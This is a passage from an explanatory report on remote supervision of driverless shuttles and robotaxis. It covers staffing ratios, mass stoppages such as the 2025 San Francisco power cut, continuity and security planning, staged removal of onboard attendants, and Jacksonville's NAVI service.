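The text messages had an even stronger effect. People helped 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. They relied heavily on the messages, but many of the messages were correct, so these figures don't show how often that reliance was a mistake. For safety, the more important measure is how often people notice a stuck vehicle that hasn't asked for help.

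Colley and colleagues' experiment has a similar gap. People worked best when they chose from paths the software proposed, but at least one of those paths always worked. The result shows that approving good proposals is quick and easy, but it can't show whether people would reject a bad one. An operator could test this by inserting unsafe proposals into simulator sessions and recording how many its agents approve, particularly late in a shift.

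Shuttle operators also have to avoid false alarms at stops. More than half of the unnecessary calls in the Coventry trials came while passengers were getting on or off, which took an average of 45 seconds. People were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still. Loop shuttles waited at stops for roughly two minutes, so an agent could easily mistake normal boarding for a breakdown. Participants suggested adding interior video or updates on passengers' movements.

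### Two ways to set a ratio

Rudin and colleagues describe two methods an operator could use to set its own ratio of vehicles to agents. In the bottom-up method, analysts divide each agent's work into cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech components and record how often the agent has more to do than they can handle. If this happens too often, the operator reduces the number of vehicles per agent.

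This method can show what needs to change as well as how much. If agents can follow the video but can't hold two conversations at once, the operator can add someone to take passenger calls instead of hiring another remote agent. The operator still has to decide how much overload is acceptable, which Rudin and colleagues say should depend on a risk analysis. Measuring overload also doesn't reveal the problems of having too little to do, and an agent who approves everything without looking may even appear to have an ideal workload.

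The top-down method is to raise the number of vehicles per agent until something fails, then set the ratio near that point. The US drone rules that Rudin and colleagues use as a comparison require tests in 13 categories, including weather, flight duration, route complexity and the number of aircraft per pilot. But they don't require a company to explain how it chose its ratio.

Testing the whole system captures interactions between software, staff and procedures that a workload scale could miss, but it is poor at finding rare errors. If agents handle 300 requests without a serious mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a serious mistake. A fleet of 14 shuttles that together make seven requests an hour would need about 430 hours, or seven weeks of service at 60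 hours a week. A higher ratio of shuttles to agents would require a new test. Agents who know they are being tested may also pay more attention than usual.

Setting the ratio close to the point of failure also leaves little margin for a sick colleague or a software update that increases requests. It would be safer to choose a starting ratio from workload measurements, test the system well above it and operate at the starting ratio. The tests should include long quiet shifts with occasional staged problems, because an agent can fail without being busy.

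Rudin and colleagues also draw a comparison with nursing, citing a study of hospital staffing levels from four to eight patients per nurse. Eight patients per nurse cost the least but had the highest mortality. In a second study, of intensive care, survival fell significantly when nurses' workload rose above 52 points on a standard scale, and scores below 40 were associated with better survival.

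The comparison shows that the cheapest staffing level may not be the safest and that a workload score can sometimes predict worse outcomes. It can't be used to work out how many shuttles one person should supervise, because patients need regular physical care, while a shuttle may drive for hours without help. The intensive care result is also an association. Sicker patients need more nursing and are more likely to die, so a researcher has to separate the effect of illness from the effect of staffing. Mortality was lower when nurses had fewer patients, but the Coventry participants made more unnecessary interventions when they had only three vehicles.

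### Ratios in use

The ratio of vehicles to staff depends heavily on which vehicles and which staff are counted. Waymo's figures from February 2026 work out to 43 robotaxis per agent on duty for the whole fleet, or about 23 counting only those likely to be on the road. If each agent works 33 productive hours a week, Waymo would need about 356 employees to keep 70 on duty around the clock, or one employee for every eight robotaxis in the fleet.

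The fleet size and the number of agents in the ratio also have to come from the same date. In late August 2026, FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* repeated the figure of roughly 70 agents, citing Automotive World, but gave no fleet size. Dividing a later fleet size by the February staffing level could overstate how many vehicles each agent covered.

Job titles are just as unreliable. Remote assistants at Bot Auto, a Houston company that operates driverless trucks, talk to police and firefighters and can help shut down a truck, but FreightWaves reports that they do none of the driving. Waymo's agents advise the ADS on driving decisions. Shi and colleagues found similar confusion in research and official documents. One United Nations document uses "remote management" to cover driving, monitoring and assistance. Other authors use it only for work unrelated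 to driving, such as dispatching.

Figures from research projects aren't necessarily comparable either. In HAVOC, a project that Colley and colleagues describe, participants monitored 10 automated trucks and stepped in during five events, two of which required a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers chose 10 trucks for the study, so that number isn't a demonstrated safe limit. The Dutch truck simulation's 0.6 operators per truck equals about 1.7 trucks per operator.

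| Source | Vehicles per person | The person's task | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 in the fleet; about 23 on the road | Answers requests | Company report; on-road figure is an estimate |
| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | 5–7 | Watches and passes on problems | Experiment |
| Colley and colleagues | 1–3 requesting help at once | Guides cars through road works | Experiment |
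| HAVOC | 10 | Watches, assists and sometimes drives | Number chosen for a study |
| *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* | 18–66 | Watches highway merges | Calculation |
| Dutch truck simulation | 1.7 | Drives entire trips remotely | Simulation |

A town choosing a shuttle company could ask each bidder how many shuttles carry passengers per agent on duty during the busiest hour. The bidder should also say whether its agents watch the shuttles continuously, whether they ever drive them and what other duties they have. Without those answers, the town can't tell whether a company advertising 20 shuttles per agent has more reliable vehicles than one advertising five, or has nobody watching them.

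## What happens when many shuttles need help at once?

One event can stop 14 shuttles at once, often when the roads are full and the agents are already busy. The Erlang C staffing estimates do not account for this because they assume that requests arrive independently, in which case 14 shuttles would essentially never need help at the same moment.

A single event can leave many shuttles needing help at once. A power cut can turn off every traffic light on a route, and a flood or stadium crowd can block the same street for one shuttle after another. A failed or overloaded mobile network can cut off every vehicle that uses it, and a software fault can stop vehicles that are miles apart. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a "system malfunction," AP reported.

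One problem can also lead to another. After the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco in 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis stalled in gridlock, and crews had to tow several that then ran out of battery (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

### Fourteen shuttles and two agents

Suppose a power cut stops all 14 shuttles in the example fleet at once. Each of the two agents on duty takes three minutes per shuttle, so they start helping two shuttles immediately, two more after three minutes, and so on. The last two wait 18 minutes for help. The table shows how that wait changes with the number of agents and the handling time.

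| Agents available | Handling time | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the other is on a break) | 3 min | 19.5 min | 39 min |
| 2 | 3 min | 9 min | 18 min |
| 2 | 6 min | 18 min | 36 min |
| 2 | 1 min | 3 min | 6 min |
| 4 | 3 min | 4 min | 9 min |
| 7 | 3 min | 1.5 min | 3 min |

In ordinary conditions, these two agents kept the average wait to six seconds. They are no slower now, but they have seven shuttles each.

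With attendants aboard, 14 people would already be at the scene. Each could talk to passengers immediately and, if the shuttle still worked, drive it out of the lane. Attendants can also warn traffic and help people off, though they can't repair a software fault either. The number of attendants also grows with the fleet, whereas a command center saves money by having fewer agents than shuttles.

### The San Francisco power cut

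The best-documented mass stoppage involved robotaxis. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

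Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller timeline. Some signals went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo's own facilities lost power and it began recalling some cars. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and agents took longer to answer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could stop several times, and some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car.

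Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how many agents were working. The number of dark signals alone doesn't seem to explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken about 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes for each of the 70 agents Waymo later said it keeps on duty. The requests may have come in a short burst, taken much longer than usual to answer or reached only some of the agents. A shuttle operator therefore can't rely on a daily total to plan for a surge.

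Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in assistance requests during the outage had also delayed its hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA. City staff called the hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site that covered the hearing. The mayor eventually reached the company through its executives.

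Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Almost six hours passed between the first traffic signals going dark and the suspension of service, which supports this reading. Waymo told the hearing that it had kept running so passengers could finish their trips, and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

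Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. It says incident managers are on duty around the clock and it has given hotline staff more training. But at the hearing, it declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

### Ten stopped cars in North Beach

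A much smaller cluster had blocked traffic in San Francisco two years earlier. On the night of August 11, 2023, about ten GM Cruise robotaxis stopped on two narrow streets in the North Beach neighborhood, Fortune (2023) reported. Several more driverless cars stalled near a music festival in Golden Gate Park. A police officer there drove one Cruise car out of the way but couldn't take control of the others, and the street eventually had to close.

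Cruise first blamed the North Beach stoppage on the festival, which it said had overloaded the mobile network. The festival was roughly four miles away, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. Days later, Cruise instead told KTVU (*Outside Lands not to blame*, 2023) that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with the first car, which stopped to wait for a remote advisor, and that other Cruise cars queued behind it. Limited bandwidth then slowed the advisors' help, Cruise said. The cars were moving again after about 15 minutes.

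Cruise may also have been short of staff. SFist (2023) quotes a social media post whose author had heard on a police scanner that every Cruise agent was busy. The evidence is weak, but a shortage would fit the revised account, in which Cruise's cars were also getting remote help in crowds near the festival.

In the 2025 power cut, the line of robotaxis behind the first stopped car mattered more than why that car had stopped. Stanford CIS, an internet law center, noted afterward that some robotaxis had blocked others, so agents might need to free particular cars first. Sending each request to the next available agent can get this order wrong. An agent might spend three minutes on the fourth vehicle in a line, which can't move until the first one does.

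### When a stopped vehicle is the hazard

Stopping is usually the safest response when one vehicle can't handle a situation, but the stopped vehicle may block other people who need the road. During the power cut, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. SFCTA says they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

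*When Stopping Fails* lists other cases. In one, according to testimony at a 2024 California hearing, a driverless vehicle blocked emergency vehicles responding to a mass shooting. In another, several robotaxis in Austin, Texas, pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases," according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

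California will now penalize robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). In the 14-shuttle example, agents would reach every shuttle within that limit. But a person in cardiac arrest can't wait 18 minutes for an ambulance, so an operator needs a much stricter target for any shuttle blocking an emergency crew.

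Passengers can be in danger too. Caixin Global (2026) reported that some passengers in Wuhan were stranded on an expressway and others got out among moving traffic. Police said nobody was hurt, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. AP describes a passenger whose screen promised staff in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and finally opened the door and left. A recorded promise that makes sense for a single breakdown is probably false when 100 vehicles break down at once.

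### What carries over to shuttles

A shuttle service is unlikely to have 829 vehicles in one neighborhood, and a fleet of four can block at most four places at once. Slow shuttles also stay off expressways, so passengers who get out face slower traffic. The operator knows every traffic light and fire station on the route in advance.

In other ways, a shuttle fleet is more vulnerable than a robotaxi fleet. Robotaxis spread out across a city and can take another street, but shuttles on one loop share the same lights, cell towers and lanes. If one stops in a narrow lane, the rest will probably be stuck behind it within a lap. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, said that when the first robotaxi in a line gets confused, the others "turn into paperweights." Shuttles can also be harder to move out of the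 way. The officer in San Francisco could at least sit behind a steering wheel, but the Loop's shuttles didn't have one.

Dark traffic lights may be a bigger problem for some shuttles than they were for Waymo. The Charlotte shuttle depended on a data link with the signals, and its attendant drove through when the link failed. Without an attendant, each shuttle would need help at every dark light on every lap.

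Suppose the 14 shuttles run on loops that normally take 22 minutes, with four dark traffic lights on each loop. Two agents who take three minutes per request can handle 40 requests an hour, so each shuttle gets through a light about every 21 minutes and a lap takes 84 minutes. If agents needed only one minute per request, a lap would take about half an hour. Requests continue after the first wave because each shuttle that is cleared drives on to the next dark light.

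An ADS that handles dark traffic lights by itself would remove most of those requests, but police often direct traffic by hand during a power cut. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 partly because its cars had trouble at manually controlled intersections. Until a shuttle can follow an officer's signals, it may be safer to stop service before police take over the intersections.

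### Pulling the fleet in early

Often the most useful response is for the center to tell every shuttle to go to a safe place, let its passengers off and wait, rather than answer each request separately. This works only while traffic is still moving, the data link is up and the batteries have charge.

Rudin and colleagues expect the center's manager or shift leaders to have authority to take immediate measures, while a longer suspension may need approval from senior management. The person on shift should be able to pause service without calling an executive first, but the decision to resume it can wait for a meeting.

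An automatic alarm would help that person act in time, provided chance clusters of requests rarely set it off. At the example fleet's normal rate of seven requests an hour, three requests would arrive within five minutes by chance dozens of times a week. Six would do so only about once every seven weeks, so six would be a reasonable threshold for that fleet. A smaller fleet would need a lower one. A report of a power cut or flood on the route should also trigger a decision, before any requests arrive.

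A fixed route makes it easy to choose stopping places in advance. With five places spaced evenly around a 2.2-mile loop, a shuttle would never be more than about 0.44 miles from the next place, or four and a half minutes at 6 mph. Each place needs room for several shuttles and step-free access to the sidewalk, and it must be clear of fire stations and hospital entrances. The operator should check the places regularly, since a parked truck or a snowbank can make one unusable. Shuttles that have already been stopped by the software fault or flood can't reach any of these places.

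Suspending service can strand passengers. The December power outage also forced San Francisco's regional trains and light rail to reduce service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so passengers who had to leave a shuttle might have found no other way home. A wheelchair user may be unable to leave until someone comes to undo the straps. The center should send help to that shuttle first, unless another shuttle is blocking an emergency crew.

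### Extra agents, field crews and links

To reach every shuttle within three minutes, the example center would need seven agents on duty instead of two. At 1.8 people per post, the five extra posts would take nine more employees. That is as many as the whole service needs in ordinary conditions, and few operators would pay for them.

Cross-training is cheaper. If the supervisor and the passenger support worker could also answer requests from shuttles, the longest wait would fall from 18 minutes to nine. But 14 stopped shuttles could hold up to 210 passengers, many of them trying to call, and the supervisor would also be talking to the city and deciding whether to suspend service. A recorded message to every cabin could reduce the number of calls, as long as it doesn't promise help that isn't coming. Staff on call at home would probably arrive too late for the first requests, although they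 could help with an outage that lasts all evening.

A company that serves several towns can move agents to the town that needs them most. This works best if the towns are far apart, because neighboring towns may lose power in the same storm. Rudin and colleagues recommend training staff to handle several incidents at once, since the right response may differ from how they would handle each incident alone. A drill could start with 14 requests, a call from the fire department and a passenger who feels ill, and test which the agents deal with first. Rudin and colleagues also suggest a triage team to receive reports and pass them on. In a small center, the team could be one person, with a separate phone line for first responders.

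Field crews are the scarcest resource. In San Francisco, only about 4% of the stops ended with a manual retrieval. At that rate, one shuttle at most would need retrieval if all 14 stopped once. A software failure like the one in Wuhan might require a visit to every shuttle. At 30 minutes per visit, a single responder would need seven hours, and longer in gridlock. Bus mechanics and towing companies could help, but they would also be busy in a citywide emergency. Speakers at the San Francisco hearing raised the idea of Waymo paying workers from companies such as DoorDash to assist stalled cars. People without training could close a door or report what they see, but they shouldn't move a shuttle or lift a passenger.

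Backup data links have a similar weakness. A second mobile carrier helps when the first one fails, but a large crowd may overload both, and a power cut may shut down towers that they share. An order to pull in needs far less capacity than live video, so it may still get through a congested network. A shuttle's software could also make it drive to the next stopping place and wait if it loses contact with the center for a set time.

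### Losing the command center

All of these measures depend on a working center. A power cut, fire alarm, flood or cyberattack could shut it down while every shuttle is running normally. The first requests for help would then go unanswered, including those from passengers who pressed the call button.

Rudin and colleagues say every center should have a continuity plan for moving its work elsewhere. They cite advice from the Federal Emergency Management Agency that a backup center should have the same capabilities as the main one. The operator has to decide how long the main center can be down and how quickly the backup must take over. If staff need 30 minutes to drive to the backup center, the operator needs a plan for the shuttles during that time. A second center that is already staffed could take over almost immediately, but it would then have twice as many shuttles to supervise.

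The replacement agents may also not know the streets. Rudin and colleagues suggest giving them interactive maps, summaries of recent local incidents and a briefing from experienced local staff. If people can't move to one site, they could talk over voice loops, which are shared audio channels like those used by space shuttle controllers. A small operator could arrange for another company to take over if it has practiced with that company's agents and equipment.

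A cyberattack is harder to plan for because it can also hit the backup center. Rudin and colleagues recommend giving separate sites hardware and software that do the same job but are configured differently, so that one attack is less likely to disable both sites. But they warn that staff who move to another site struggle if its systems are unfamiliar. An operator could reduce this problem by keeping the agents' screens the same at each site and varying the equipment behind them.

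An attacker who keeps the center running may be more dangerous than one who shuts it down. They could send false answers to shuttles' requests, or use the fleet-wide order to make every shuttle stop in a traffic lane. Requiring two people to approve that order would make misuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a flood. It might be better to let one person send shuttles to the approved stopping places and require a second person to approve any other fleet-wide order. The ADS would still have to refuse unsafe instructions, whoever sent them.

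Rudin and colleagues also recommend regular security training for all staff and a written plan that sets out each person's role in a breach. The plan should cover how to run or stop the service if staff can no longer trust their screens. For a shuttle fleet, that probably means having each vehicle continue to the next stopping place and stay there until a responder has checked it in person.

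## How have operators moved from attendants to remote supervision?

A few shuttle services have carried passengers with no staff aboard, mostly on routes that were short, slow or closed to cars. The best-known American attempt to do this on ordinary city streets, in Jacksonville, Florida, did not remove its attendants, who were still at the wheel after a year of service. The transit agency then ran short of money, and the service is due to stop at the end of December 2026.

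### A transition in six stages

Operators can hand over the attendant's work in stages, so that if something goes wrong they can tell which change caused it. The table shows one cautious sequence.

| Stage | Evidence for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Attendant in charge | Every common cause of takeovers has a remote or automatic remedy | A crash or fall that nobody can explain (pause the service) |
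| Attendant aboard, center handles every request | Short waits in the busiest hour and no serious wrong answers | The shuttle acts on a wrong answer, or waits grow |
| Attendant acts only in emergencies | A long run with no emergency that the ADS should have handled | The attendant has to prevent a collision |
| Staff at stops or in a following car | Agents notice staged emergencies, and help arrives in time | A passenger waits too long for physical help |
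| Unattended at limited hours | The same results in each new condition, such as darkness or rain | A missed emergency, or a mass stoppage that overwhelms the center |
| Full service | Regular drills and reviews confirm earlier results | New software, a new vehicle or a changed route |

While the attendant is in charge, the operator's main task is to keep a good log. In Charlotte, Beep sent weekly reports on ridership, ramp use, hours of service, suspensions, speed and time in autonomous mode, along with each disengagement and its reported cause, according to *CASSI at UNC Charlotte* (2024), the North Carolina transportation department's guide to the data. An operator planning to remove attendants should also record how long each problem lasted and whether the attendant had to act at once, because disengagements include both driving around a parked van and stopping a foot from a cyclist. Without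 an attendant, the parked van would cause a delay, but the cyclist could be hurt.

By that standard, the Charlotte shuttle was not ready to move to the next stage. The operator would first have had to fix the shuttle's unreliable data link with the traffic lights or show that remote agents could safely approve each crossing.

Once the center takes over requests, the attendant leaves all non-urgent problems to it, including passengers' questions. The test for serious mistakes covers 3,000 requests. The example fleet of 14 shuttles would take about seven weeks to complete it, and a fleet of four would take 25 weeks.

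Attendants can spoil this test by stepping in. If the shuttle has been stuck for two minutes and passengers are getting impatient, the attendant will be tempted to drive around the obstacle. If the attendant does, the operator should count it as a request the remote center failed to resolve.

When attendants act only in emergencies, the operator is mainly testing the automated driving system (ADS), but the attendants must still be ready to act. In 2017, a delivery truck backed into an automated shuttle in Las Vegas. The NTSB found that the truck driver's actions were the probable cause, but that the attendant contributed by not being in a position to take manual control. The operator should rotate attendants so they stay alert, and should keep the manual controls within reach.

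A record with no emergency takeovers at this stage is weaker evidence than it looks. If a fleet drives 60,000 miles without one, the true rate could still be as high as one every 20,000 miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fourteen shuttles averaging 6 mph for 60 hours a week would cover 60,000 miles in about 12 weeks, but at that rate they would have an emergency takeover about every four weeks.

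To rule out an emergency rate above one per million miles, the fleet would need to drive three million miles without an emergency, which would take more than 11 years. So a shuttle operator can't rely on its own mileage alone to show that its shuttles are safe. It also needs closed-course tests, simulations of what would have happened if attendants hadn't intervened, and records from other places that use the same ADS in similar conditions.

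The operator can then take staff out of the cabin but keep them nearby, either at stops or in a car behind the shuttle. Passengers ride alone, so this is the first real test of whether agents notice a fall, a collapse or a threat. Real emergencies will probably be too rare to measure how often agents miss them, so the operator should stage some without warning the agents. Even if the agents notice all 20 staged collapses, they could still miss up to 14% of real ones. Sixty drills without a miss would lower that limit to about 5%.

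Staff in the following car should wait for the center to send them. If they step in whenever they see a problem, the operator won't learn whether its agents would have noticed. They should also sometimes start from the depot, because the operator can't measure how long passengers would normally wait if help is always 100 feet away. A following car also protects the shuttle from being hit from behind, so the operator still has to test how other drivers behave when the car is gone.

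An operator could begin unattended service on dry weekdays between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., when passengers are rarely alone and agents aren't at their busiest. It could then add rush hour, rain, evenings and event crowds one at a time, because a month of quiet middays wouldn't show how the service would work late in the evening. The operator should also be able to put attendants back within a day, which means keeping some of them on staff and their skills current.

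Even in full service, the operator has to bring attendants back after a major change. A small software update might need only a few days of checks. A new ADS would need most of the sequence again, because the old log comes from a different system.

### What Jacksonville planned

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority (JTA), which runs the city's buses, opened the Neighborhood Autonomous Vehicle Innovation service, or NAVI, on June 30, 2025. NAVI vans run on a 3.5-mile loop with 12 stops between downtown and the football stadium, mostly in ordinary traffic but with a dedicated lane near the stadium. NAVI was the first phase of a larger plan to replace the Skyway, an elevated downtown monorail, with automated vehicles.

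JTA bought 14 electric Ford vans, which each hold about nine passengers, and fitted them with an ADS from the British company Oxa. Eight were running on opening day, according to News4JAX's *The City spent $5.5M on driverless public shuttles* (2025). A trip around the loop took 15 to 20 minutes, an average of about 10 to 14 mph, which was roughly twice as fast as the Charlotte shuttle.

Beep (2025) announced that it would operate and maintain the service under a five-year contract, which JTA's *U2C NAVI Case Study* values at $36 million. The case study also describes a command center that continuously monitors the vans and can "remotely intervene," which could mean anything from approving a path to driving the van.

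The control center opened two months before the service did. When the center opened, JTA's chief executive, Nat Ford, said that attendants would ride at first to make passengers comfortable and answer their questions. JTA would remove them six months to a year later, according to Jacksonville Today's *Autonomous vehicles move closer as control center opens* (2025).

In June, Ford gave the same timetable but added that the decision would depend on the vans' performance and "the number of times they have to intervene," as quoted in Jacksonville Today's *Self-driving JTA vans hit the road Monday* (2025). On opening day, Moye, Beep's chief executive, told News4JAX that attendants would stay "likely for the first year" because passengers needed to get used to the technology, the same reason Ford had given in April.

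These two reasons for having attendants call for different evidence. If attendants are there to reassure people, an operator could survey passengers and remove the attendants once passengers are comfortable. If they are there to intervene, the operator has to show that intervention is no longer needed. Ford's June condition was the better one, but the articles give no maximum number of interventions, and neither executive described any stage between an attendant in every van and none at all.

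JTA's case study describes extra staff at the stops for the first three months, when attendants and "ambassadors" answered questions both there and aboard the vans. This resembles the stage with staff at stops, but because each van still had an attendant, JTA couldn't learn whether help from the curb would be enough.

### What the first year showed

In its first year, NAVI carried more than 15,200 passengers and drove more than 61,000 miles in autonomous mode, "without a safety incident caused by ..." according to JTA (2026). The anniversary figures reported in METRO Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026) and Sustainable Bus' *Jacksonville’s autonomous bus project NAVI completes first year* (2026) don't include how often attendants intervened, which Ford had named as a test for removing them.

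The mileage can't replace it. Even after 61,000 miles without an incident, the true rate could be one every 20,000 miles, or three a year for this service. Attendants may also have prevented incidents that would otherwise have counted against the ADS, so the clean record applies to the van with an attendant aboard.

The figures also leave out the miles that attendants drove. NAVI was scheduled to run a van every seven minutes, 12 hours a day, on weekdays. With about 250 service days a year, that would require roughly 90,000 miles, and the autonomous mileage is about two-thirds of that. JTA may have run fewer trips than planned, attendants may have driven some of the trips, or both. The explanation matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to remove attendants.

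Sustainable Bus also reports that the service operated through more than 80 detours. Detours are a demanding test for vans that follow a precisely mapped path, which Moye compared to "virtual rails." On opening day, a van braked abruptly for new construction cones. The detours are strong evidence for the ADS if it handled most of them by itself, but if attendants drove them, NAVI needed a human driver for a detour about every three service days.

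In the only publicly known crash, a person was driving a van with a passenger aboard when it jumped a curb and hit a light pole, losing a mirror, according to Action News Jax's *Schedule and safety concerns with JTA's new NAVI service*. Internal reports showed that the van had been switching between autonomous and manual modes. JTA blamed human error, and the driver lost their job.

JTA's explanation may be correct, and it could even be an argument for removing attendants. But repeatedly switching between modes is known to be able to make a person lose track of who is driving. An investigator would want to know why the van changed modes so often. If the ADS kept handing over control, an unattended van would have stopped in the same place and waited for a remote agent.

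NAVI's vans ran on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and stayed off the road during the Jacksonville Jaguars' home games. JTA therefore collected little evidence about evenings or large crowds, even though carrying crowds to the stadium was one of the more obvious uses for the route. The city said it had asked for the game-day pause because of construction around the stadium. An engineer who had worked on the project told Action News Jax that a U-turn in front of the stadium was a major risk and that game-day traffic patterns would probably confuse the technology.

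NAVI also had few passengers, averaging 76 a day by October 2025 against a projection of 280 by 2035, according to Jacksonville Daily Record's *Duval DOGE probes ‘disappointing’ ridership numbers for autonomous shuttle system* (2025). Ford told a city council committee that downtown redevelopment had been slower than expected and that the figures were no guide to the next 15 years. Monthly ridership peaked at 1,924 in August 2025, as Action News Jax's *‘Ready to pull the plug’* (2026) reported, and was about half that in May 2026.

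Some of those passengers were JTA staff. In August, an internal email had urged employees to ride during working hours because "we are in dire need of riders." More than 50 employees, consultants and interns signed up for at least one two-and-a-half-hour shift, totaling 840 hours. Ford said they were ambassadors who introduced the service to the public, a common practice in transit.

Employees make poor test passengers for unattended service. They know how the van works, they have a reason to be patient, and their presence may make other passengers feel safer. The 61,000 miles equal about 17,400 laps, so an average lap carried fewer than one passenger. Many vans must have been empty for much of the day, and the year of service produced far less experience with passengers than with traffic.

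### Why the attendants stayed

Wilson (2026) reports in *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?* that in October 2026, 15 months after the launch, each van still needed an attendant behind the wheel at all times. The deadline Ford set in 2025 had passed at the end of June. JTA did not respond to Wilson's request for comment.

JTA's publications describe what the attendants did but don't explain why they stayed beyond the planned year. The case study presents them as part of a "hybrid safety model" that provides oversight, customer service and public trust. In August 2026, JTA officials told Roman (*Jacksonville’s NAVI Project Charts a New Course for Autonomous Public Transportation*, 2026) that autonomous public transportation could be "safely and successfully deployed today," although the service they were describing had never run without a person at the wheel.

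Critics have concluded that the technology wasn't ready. Ennis Davis, a local transportation planner, told Wilson that it is "still risky" and that JTA hasn't kept many of its promises. The hard braking, the stadium U-turn and the missing intervention count are all consistent with this view, but none shows that the vans failed a test. JTA could still answer the critics by publishing the monthly number of interventions.

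Davis and Wilson also point to federal rules outside JTA's control. In the case study, JTA complains that federal vehicle standards require equipment such as steering wheels, and that a manufacturer needs about a year to get an exemption. This is a serious obstacle for the Holon Mover, the purpose-built 15-passenger shuttle that JTA wanted to use from 2027, but a weaker explanation for the attendants in the current fleet. JTA (2025) chose Ford vans because they could meet the federal standards, and the vans would still have steering wheels without attendants on board. Other permit requirements may have prevented JTA from removing the attendants, but JTA hasn't named one as the reason.

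Trouble with the software supplier, Oxa, is another possible explanation. In 2025, JTA learned that Oxa was leaving the passenger transport business and would end its service at the end of the year. Ford told council members that switching to another supplier could take up to six months, during which people would have to drive the vans, according to Action News Jax's *Software issue could put the brakes on self-driving function of NAVI shuttles*. Balfour Beatty, the project's main contractor, later said it understood that JTA had a solution and that service would continue without interruption.

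Removing attendants would have been hard to justify when Oxa, the developer, was due to leave. JTA might have had nobody to fix later faults, and it would have had to start collecting evidence again if it changed to another ADS. The timing also fits, because Oxa's departure was planned for exactly six months after the launch, when the period for removing attendants was supposed to begin. But this is an inference, and nobody at JTA or Beep has publicly made the connection.

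There may also have been little reason to remove the attendants quickly. The service carried roughly 60 passengers a day and had been much criticized, so the first crash without an attendant would have put it at risk for the benefit of very few people. Ford still hoped to expand it, however. Jacksonville Today's *Autonomous NAVI shuttles could extend to the Beaches* (2026) reported him saying in January 2026 that the vans could serve the city's beaches during the tourist season.

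The software problem is the most plausible of these explanations, perhaps combined with an intervention rate that was too high. JTA could have had several reasons, and they could have changed over the year. The public record shows only that JTA set a deadline and named a test, that the deadline passed, and that JTA's anniversary figures did not include the test result.

### Why the service is stopping

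The suspension was part of a wider financial crisis. Wilson reports that JTA had a $39 million budget shortfall, laid off nearly 200 people and closed the Skyway. Ford had announced in July 2026 that he would resign the following January. In late August, the interim chief executive, Cleveland Ferguson, said that "everything is on the table" for the automated transit program, according to Jacksonville Today's *JTA* (2026). In January, News4JAX's *JTA fare cuts came amid budget shortfall, lower NAVI ridership* (2026) had reported that the next phase, which would have adapted the Skyway's structure for automated shuttles, was expected to cost $247 million.

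JTA is due to suspend NAVI on January 1, 2027, and the last scheduled day of service is Thursday, December 31, 2026. A post in a local transit forum quotes a September 17 News4JAX article that gives the suspension date and an expected saving of about $487,000 a month (*Let's Get Back to the Basics at JTA*, thread started by thelakelander, 2026). Some coverage in October described NAVI as already paused, but JTA had only announced the pause by then.

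In the same quotation, Ferguson said the vans would go back to manual operation because the private operator's software was about to expire. This suggests that whatever solution JTA found in 2025 lasted only about a year. The vans' future is also somewhat uncertain, since JTA could park them or use them as ordinary vans with drivers.

The budget explains why the service is ending but not why attendants were still aboard. The center monitored vans that had someone at the wheel, so NAVI never relied on remote supervision, and JTA never had to find out whether its agents could manage alone. The suspension therefore does not show that remote supervision failed.

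During a pause, JTA will still lose some of what it learned. Attendants and agents will find other jobs, the streets will change, and the next vans may use another ADS. If JTA restarts the service, it should expect to begin again with an attendant in charge, though it could still use its logs to identify which parts of the loop cause trouble. Ford had also warned the council in November 2025 that pausing NAVI would put $25.5 million in federal and state funding at risk.

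### Services that ran without staff

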